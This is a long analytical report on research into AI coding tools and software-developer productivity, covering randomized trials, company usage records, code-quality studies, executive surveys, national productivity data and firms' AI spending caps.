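A trial of newer tools found the opposite effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects and collected data from February to June 2025. The developers provided 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill among developers could not distort the result. According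 to Platformer, they mostly used Cursor with models of the Claude 3.5 generation.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced that time by 20%. Fortune reports that the result surprised the researchers too.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because METR's developers were experienced and worked on established projects, and experienced developers also gained little from Copilot. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows people down, in mature codebases. They found no study designed to test this. Some support comes from the company that set out to double its merged pull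 requests, where adopting AI was associated with a larger rise in output in newer codebases than in older ones.

Both results are out of date. The Copilot experiments tested a tool that completed lines of code, and METR's trial ended before most developers started giving whole tasks to agents.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR tried to update its result with a new trial that began in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 others from a wider range of projects submitted more than 800 tasks.

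Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows a speed-up on its own. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial underestimated the effect because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

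Some turned down the trial for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so it would save 27% overall. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial finds a saving of 5%. The random draw makes a fair comparison between the tasks that people submit, but the trial doesn't measure how much time AI would save on the tasks they leave out.

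Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the tasks they do finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and between 5% and 25% depending on the context. It found a larger speed-up on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Developers were presumably most inclined to hold these tasks back from the experiment, which supports METR's view that its estimate is too low.

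Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. For some, the quality of their work changed with AI, for example because they wrote more or fewer tests. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have stayed away because of the pay, not because they didn't want to work without AI.

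Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials might persuade more people to take part. METR is also considering trials that assign each developer, instead of each task, to an AI or no-AI group. Developers would then have less opportunity to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

Trials also become more expensive as the tools improve, because someone still has to do part of the work without AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. At $150 an hour, METR would pay $3,000 for such a task to be done without AI.

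### Records of use at Microsoft

Companies can avoid the problem of refusal by studying records of every developer's work. But developers choose whether and when to use AI, so those who use it may differ from those who don't.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. From January 2026, many of these engineers began using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, an agent version of Copilot that takes typed commands. Engineers who tried Copilot CLI differed from those who didn't. Those who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. The odds were 82% higher if an engineer's manager used it, and more than three times as high if over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager used it.

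To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared engineers who used either tool between January 5 and 11 with engineers who never used either. They included only people who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout and left out those with unusually many or few.

Adopters might merge more pull requests than non-users anyway, so the researchers built what they call a synthetic control. They divided the non-users at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day. They then fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data, combining the ten averages to match the adopters' output as it changed over time. For the 115 days after the rollout, they used this model and the non-users' output to predict what the adopters would have merged without the tools.

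For example, suppose adopters had always merged 1.5 times as many pull requests as non-users. If non-users merge 0.5 per day after the rollout, the model predicts 0.75 for adopters. If adopters actually merge 0.93, the estimated effect is a 24% increase.

That was the size of the effect at Microsoft, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Like difference-in-differences, the method removes shared influences and any lasting gap between the groups. To check that the method did not produce a rise regardless of the date, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date of October 6, 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, which was not statistically different from zero.

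But the check can't detect something that changed for adopters in January. An engineer who starts a big project after the holidays has a reason to install an agent that week, and would have merged more pull requests even without it. Engineers who adopted in the first week may also have been keener than most, so later adopters could gain less. Microsoft started ranking its heaviest AI users that month, which gave some engineers a reason to use AI whether or not it helped them.

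In other ways, the 24% estimate may understate the effect of AI as a whole, because it measures what the new agents added to the older tools. Microsoft's engineers had already been able to use Copilot in their code editors for several years.

The gain also lasted throughout the study. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where an initial rise had disappeared by the third month. They suggest that the newer tools may be one reason this gain lasted.

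### Comparing an engineer's own weeks

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another, as the JetBrains study did. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days.

The pattern could arise even if agents had no effect on output, so it isn't enough for a manager to conclude that everyone should use an agent every day. Suppose that every working day, an engineer merges one pull request and opens the agent out of habit. A full week then has five days of AI use and five merged pull requests, while a week with two days of leave has three of each. The week with more AI use looks 67% more productive. The researchers adjusted for events that affected everyone in the same week, such as public holidays, but this does not remove the effect of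 one engineer's leave.

Weeks full of small fixes could also distort the comparison, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association. They are somewhat reassured by a study from Heilman and colleagues, who designed this kind of comparison. That study adjusted for how much effort people put in and still found that output rose with the intensity of AI use.

The comparison between the two tools is harder to interpret. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, compared with their own weeks without the tool. But Claude Code went mainly to selected divisions, whose work may have differed. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

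The main estimate agrees fairly well with other evidence from the same period. At the company with the doubling target, the plausible gain was between 14% and 46%. METR's late-2025 trial measured time rather than output, but a developer who takes 18% less time per task can finish 22% more tasks in the same hours (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22). The agreement is partly luck, because METR's interval is wide. Still, an average gain of about a fifth to a quarter seems a reasonable estimate for the tools of late 2025 and early 2026.

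### Why developers feel faster than they are

Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but when METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

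The two answers can differ because people may count time saved on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, as some respondents at JetBrains perhaps did. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on an experiment. With AI, the same work takes 30 hours, and the researcher uses the other ten to build an interactive chart that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher appears to work three times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the chart. If the chart is worth as much as eight hours of work on the experiment, the researcher produces only 1.2 times as much value as before.

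The same problem affects some calculations based on records. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. These figures cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, and like the hours saved on the chart, they can include work that nobody would have done by hand.

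This can't explain why developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged the time their tasks took, because they chose the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. They may have confused effort with time. An AI tool does much of the typing and leaves the developer to wait, read and correct, which may feel shorter because it is less tiring. Developers also never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they can't check their impression.

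People can overlook other changes in their work as well. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang et al., 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI. AI users wrote much more code than before, but also deleted much more and switched between tasks more often. In a separate survey of 62 developers, respondents said their productivity had risen but noticed little change in these other habits.

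The wording of survey questions can also hide negative effects. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants. They note that someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become slower. A survey that offers only this statement cannot distinguish the two.

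| Type of result in the review | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived (90 results) | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| What researchers measured (77 results) | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

Measured results were positive less often than perceived ones and negative about twice as often. The review counts only the direction of each result, so a 2% gain counts the same as a 50% gain. Some papers contributed several results, which makes the difference less certain than it appears from the totals. More than half of the measured results were still positive, so developers are often right that AI helps them, even when they overstate how much.

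METR has reasons to doubt the largest answers in its survey. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR was able to review public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who know about the early-2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

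The median respondent also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was during the months when METR's 16 developers were taking 19% longer with AI. Both results could be correct, since the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but people's memories are weak evidence of past gains.

### When the employer asks

A survey by an employer that requires AI use may be biased further. If AI use counts in performance reviews, employees may worry that reporting no benefit will make them look unskilled or uncooperative. Even if the survey is anonymous, people on a small team may suspect that someone could identify them. Employees who have spent months meeting a quota may also prefer to think that the time was well spent.

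Fear of layoffs could have the opposite effect, leading developers to underreport the time AI saves them. Someone who reports saving 20 hours a week has told the employer that half their working time may be unnecessary. Which fear is stronger probably depends on whether the company has recently rewarded people for using AI or dismissed people because of it. Asking the same questions twice, once in the employer's name and once through an outsider who keeps individual answers secret, could help show which it is.

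AI companies have the same difficulty with their own staff. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and O'Reilly reports that they estimated a productivity gain of 50%. Anthropic later used a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models, as evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Instead of relying on individual staff, METR recommends surveying managers and productivity researchers, who may be better able to judge the value of a team's work. But managers at a company under pressure to show gains from AI may have as much reason to exaggerate as their staff.

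### How far the evidence lags behind the tools

The table puts the main results on one scale by assuming that people's working hours did not change.

| Evidence | Tools | Period | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot experiments | Code completion | 2022–2023 | +26% |
| METR's early-2025 trial | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5-era models | February–June 2025 | −16% |
| METR's late-2025 trial, returning developers | Latest tools, including agents | From August 2025 | +22%, not statistically significant |
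| METR's late-2025 trial, new developers | Latest tools, including agents | From August 2025 | +4%, not statistically significant |
| Microsoft's records | Claude Code and Copilot CLI | January–April 2026 | +24% |
| METR's survey, value of work | Respondents' own choice | February–April 2026 | +40% to +100%, as perceived |

Michels and colleagues observe that since June 2024 no model has stayed the usual choice for coding for more than about six months. By December 2026, the Microsoft records were more than seven months old, and METR's trial dated from late 2025. The JetBrains records continue into August 2026, but they show only that tokens and commits rise together, which doesn't establish that AI made anyone faster. None of these studies measures how the models released in the second half of 2026 affect developers' speed.

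The most recent estimates come from AI companies, which use new models before anyone else. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this might mean for the total output of Anthropic's researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI does not help with the other half, a standard economic formula gives

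*gain = (increase in useful code)^½*

An eightfold increase in code then makes researchers 2.8 times as productive. But developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote more lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.8 times as many. If AI makes Anthropic's code wordier by the same factor, the useful increase is only about 4.4 times, and researchers are 2.1 times as productive. One of Kwa's colleagues was more sceptical and suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, with half of it worth very little. By the same formula, researchers would then be 1.6 times as productive.

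Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. In the public version of an August 2026 document, it said that AI had sped up the research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 that autumn gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

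METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

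These figures measure how quickly a company's models improve, not how quickly its developers finish tasks. Progress in AI research also depends on computer chips, so it speeds up less than the staff do. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. If that is roughly right, AI may have sped up Anthropic's staff far more than the 24% that Microsoft measured in the spring. Anthropic's staff have unreleased models, a great deal of computing power and long practice with agents, so a bank or a retailer should not expect the same gain from buying licences.

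## How much of the extra code becomes software that people use

Faster coding benefits customers only once the code is released and someone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' extra output from lines of code to releases, using public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's data on who used Copilot. AI users wrote far more code than before, but released only a little more software.

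### From lines of code to releases

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which Copilot introduced in 2022, and two kinds of agents that spread in 2025. One kind works alongside the developer, as Claude Code usually does. The other works on a task independently and returns a finished pull request, as OpenAI's Codex can.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did but had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing each person's output with their own average over the previous 11 weeks.

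The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, after the first burst of experimentation. With all three generations of tools together, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Considered separately, agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases by 20%.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete only | Agents working alongside the developer only | All three generations together |
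|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column adds up estimates from different people, since the autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025. The 30% rise in releases was not observed in any single group. Agents that work alone add nothing to the releases figure because they cannot publish a release.

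These averages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 30, the average gain is 125%, but their combined commits rise by only 57%. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. An employer of full-time developers should expect a gain closer to 62%.

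The evidence that AI tools increase the amount of code is much stronger than the evidence that they increase releases. To check whether people adopt tools when they are about to work harder, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits and 12% more releases. Docker may itself help people release software. But if these increases came entirely from when developers chose to adopt it, the same bias could account for more than half of the 20% rise in releases with agents and all of the 10% rise with autocomplete, but only about a fifth of the rise in commits with agents.

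The releases figure also comes from a minority of the sample, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Of about 17,300 Claude Code users in the analysis of commits, 2,800 had done so. The figure therefore leaves out people who published their first program with an agent's help. Claude Code users released 29% more, while users of Codex and of Copilot's agent mode released about as much as before, though the last two estimates are imprecise. The difference may be due to the tools or to the people who chose them.

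The records end in March 2026, when the gains were still changing. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

### Why unlimited code would have a limited effect

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A pull request, for example, needs commits, but it also needs someone to decide which commits belong together and whether they are right. If AI multiplies the commits but people have no more time for this work, commits accumulate without becoming pull requests.

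How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so a reviewer who can check 20 changes a week passes 20 however many arrive. At very high values, extra code makes up for missing review. The researchers estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. With their other estimates, output at the next stage is multiplied by

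*(0.75 · A⁻³ + 0.25 · H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

Here *A* is the previous stage's output and *H* is human effort, each as a multiple of its level before AI. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 reflect how much each input matters before AI arrives, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.

If *H* stays at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 59%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 59%, because the first term falls to zero and 0.25^(−1/3) is 1.59. The same limiting effect occurs at each later stage, and there are five steps between lines of code and releases.

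| Code written | Output at the next stage | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | +43% | +8% |
| 3.3 times as much (autocomplete) | +55% | +9% |
| 10 times as much | +59% | +9% |
| Unlimited | +59% | +9% |

According to the model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster typing alone could bring. Extra human effort (*H*) raises output more when there is more code. Doubling *H* raises output at the next stage by 9% if the amount of code is unchanged. With ten times the code, doubling *H* almost doubles output, from 1.59 to 3.15 times the original level. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to move people and money towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

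Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%. In the model, tools that only write code can raise releases by at most 9%, so Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help at later stages, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer. If AI takes over more of the checking, the limit will rise.

The researchers acknowledge that their model is rough. They fitted its two parameters to five numbers from the autocomplete users and assumed that every stage works alike. Some of the shrinkage may also come from the units they counted. A team that releases monthly and starts putting twice as much into each version doubles its output without increasing its number of releases. Wordy AI code exaggerates the gain in lines, which makes the later drop look steeper. Docker users showed a similar pattern without any AI, with 183% more lines but only 12% more releases. Human bottlenecks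 probably explain part of the gap between code and releases, but these data can't show how much.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces to see whether the extra software reached anyone. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had long been declining, but the decline stopped at about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and they recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though that growth began before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

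Total use of the new apps did not rise. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on Google's and Chrome's) in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for phone apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

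The researchers offer two explanations and cannot tell which is right. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish something without the testing and polishing that would make people want it. In that case, AI has mostly added software nobody needs. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same limited attention in search results and recommendations, so some useful software goes unnoticed.

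They also argue that the extra apps did not help people find apps that suited them better, because a smaller share reached even a modest audience. That conclusion is too strong. If the number of new apps doubles from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings still rises from 8,400 to 11,200. Users could be switching to apps they like better without using more apps overall.

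The number of new apps in app stores is also a poor measure of what most employers get from AI. A bank's developers mainly improve an existing app or write programs that only its staff will see, and neither adds to that number.

### Cursor in open-source projects

Code keeps costing money after release, because someone has to fix it and understand it well enough to change it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, identified by the configuration files that Cursor users leave in a codebase, with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files.

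In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone by the third month. Over the whole period after adoption, commits rose by less than 3%, which could be due to chance. But warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a standard measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

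Much of this happened because the codebases grew. When He and colleagues adjusted for codebase size and pace of work, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but it still made code about 9% more complex. A company that writes code faster should therefore expect more maintenance, even if each line is as good as before.

The researchers also found that projects slowed down after warnings and complexity increased. This could create a cycle in which working faster now makes later work slower. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's benefit, and the actual increases were far smaller. They think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, projects continued to produce more code.

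Unlike volunteers, employees under an AI mandate often cannot drop a tool they dislike. A company might therefore keep the extra speed for longer but also accumulate more complicated code, though better review might prevent some of that complexity. The results also come from an early generation of tools, since Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025.

### Faults and repairs in agent-written code

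In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran automatic checkers on code before and after 302,600 commits that carried the signature of an AI tool. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one detectable problem. Nine in ten of these problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain without breaking it. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more errors than they removed and introduced about three security weaknesses for every two they fixed.

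In one project, the agent Devin wrote a call that used a variable it had never defined, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed the error 42 days later. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked in AI code were still there in the latest version. They did not run the same test on human commits, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI code has more faults than human code.

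*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they changed agent-written lines to correct faults at a 46% higher rate. In months after a project had taken in a larger share of agent code, it needed more corrections, including ones made by people.

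The difference was larger in projects that merged more code without review. The burden of maintaining agent code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed code. At the company that set out to double merged pull requests, the unreviewed share rose by 21 points. If the same relationship held there, the burden would be about 13% higher. But projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too, so more review might not remove the whole difference.

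A later study suggests that these findings depend partly on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. Code from agents that a person supervises, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code before anyone changed it. For Devin, which works alone, the result depended on the statistical method. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce.

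Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They too found no significant difference between agent and human code in how often people changed it. But whether agent code needed more corrections depended on how they sorted commits into repairs and other changes. Xia and Miller sorted them mainly by rules about file types and the wording of commit messages. The 46% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that people change agent and human code about equally often.

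Code that lasts is not necessarily good. Developers may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

Other results are mixed. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites an experiment with 151 professional developers. Independent developers who later extended the code found it no harder to work with when it had been written with AI. Michels and colleagues, however, cite figures on 22,000 developers up to May 2026 from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output.

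Some of the disagreement may arise because people used different agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, they differed more from each other than from human developers. The studies of faults all rely on checkers or repair records, which cover only the problems that a person or a tool has noticed. In interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 developers said that AI produces subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code.

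### Workslop

The same problem arises outside software. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to correct or complete. An employee can produce a ten-page report in a few minutes, and a colleague then spends an hour finding that two of its figures are wrong. Counting reports or tokens makes the employee look more productive and the colleague slower.

If 1,000 employees dealt with suspected AI-generated material at the rate reported in the JetBrains survey (55% of people spending 1.6 hours a week each), they would spend 880 hours a week on it, or the full-time work of 22 people. That is still much less than the time that agent users at JetBrains thought they had saved, and the employees would have spent some of the 880 hours checking the same work even if a person had written it.

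To measure the net effect, a company would have to ask senders and recipients about the same piece of work. If an analyst saves three hours on a report but each of its four readers spends an extra hour on it, the company loses an hour, even though the analyst truthfully reports a saving.

### What executives see in their own companies

Some of these gains and losses might cancel out within a company, so it makes sense to look at the whole company. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of companies in these countries had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Yet nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

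The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecast implies productivity gains of less than 0.5% a year, far below the gains on particular tasks that companies announce to investors.

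The results and forecasts are weak evidence about software developers. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally paid employees, 50 of whom are developers, and AI makes the developers 24% more productive, as the Microsoft records suggest. If the additional work is worth as much as the old work, the company's output rises by 1.2%. Its sales may change by more than that just because a competitor raised prices, so an executive could truthfully report no noticeable effect from AI even though the developers had become more productive.

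A company could also report a large effect that has nothing to do with its developers, perhaps because AI answers most of its customers' questions. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so most of the three years it covered came before coding agents were widespread. The executives who used AI regularly averaged only 1.5 hours a week, according to Yotzov and colleagues, so many of them were judging tools they had little experience with.

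In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that the effects of AI varied a good deal between companies, which an average may not show. They found little sign of a near-term fall in overall employment. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Routine clerical jobs were declining, and demand for skilled technical staff was rising relative to other jobs.

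### US productivity figures

National statistics are even further removed from the work of individual developers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. The bureau's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a rise of 2.2% for the second quarter, with output up 2.5% and hours worked up 0.2%.

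These figures show no surge, but productivity gains among software developers alone could hardly cause one. If developers earn 3% of all pay and become 24% more productive over two years, they add about 0.7% to national output, or less than 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. To detect that, economists would have to know to within a few tenths of a percentage point how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

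The statistics are not that precise. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. In March, it raised this to 5.2% after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. The same routine revision raised average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, a change about half as large as what the developers in the example would add each year.

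Some of the developers' gains may never appear in economic statistics. Because nobody buys the software that a company writes for its own use, statisticians value it largely by what it cost to produce. If the same developers write twice as much of it for the same pay, measured output may barely change until the software helps the company make or sell something else.

Faster growth wouldn't prove that AI had made developers more productive, either. Output per hour can rise because companies buy more machinery, because less productive businesses close, or because AI helps people in other jobs.

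### How delays can hide gains and costs

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists have since argued that a new technology raises productivity only after companies reorganize around it, and that this work can make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern called a J-curve.

For example, suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. In the first year with AI, ten of them stop making units to build automatic tests, rewrite the rules for code review and train their colleagues, so the company makes only 90. In the second year, everyone returns to production and makes 1.2 units each, for a total of 120. A survey at the end of the first year would show a 10% fall in productivity, because the tests and training do not count as output even though they make the later gain possible.

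The bottleneck model gives reason to expect such a delay in software, because a company can buy licences for coding agents in a day but needs months to hire and train people who can review the code. Demirer and colleagues found that commits jumped immediately after adoption, while releases rose gradually. They also had barely a year of data on apps from the period when coding agents were available, and a good app may need longer than that to find users.

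However, people can blame any disappointing result on a delay unless they say in advance where the gains should appear first. If companies must reorganize before they see gains, those that adopted agents early and also changed how they review and release software should pull ahead of those that only bought licences. If they do not, delay becomes a poor explanation.

Repairs can also come late. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of the problems they could trace back more than nine months were still in the code. A company that compares the six months before adoption with the six months after will count nearly all of the extra pull requests but only some of the repairs.

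## Spending caps and better ways to measure

Companies pay for AI every month, long before they can tell whether the extra code was worth having. In 2026, several companies that had urged employees to use more AI started limiting how much employees could spend on it.

Uber had used up its annual budget for Claude Code by April, the Miami Herald reported. Even if spending had stayed level after that, the year would have cost about three times the budget. Uber's chief operating officer said the company had found no clear link between AI spending and product delivery. AI may still have contributed, because work that began in February could easily be unfinished in April, but Uber had little evidence to justify the spending.

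*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Uber, Walmart and Meta were capping what employees could spend on AI, and AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot. The most enthusiastic companies were paying $7,500 per employee a month. Agents call models so often that companies' AI bills had tripled even though the price per token had collapsed.

Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences in its Experiences and Devices division, citing cost, and moved those engineers to its own Copilot CLI. Landymore (2026) reported in *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* that Jay Parikh used his August memo to tell engineers to stop maximizing tokens and to announce a new default model that uses fewer of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

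Cost seems to have driven these reversals more than evidence about productivity did. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings said people realized how expensive the tools were once the bills came in. A company can limit token use to control costs without knowing what the tokens produced, just as it could set a minimum without knowing.

### New guidance at Meta and Amazon

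At the start of September, Meta told its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). The new guidelines also dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion. Meta's spokesperson called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees saw it as a change.

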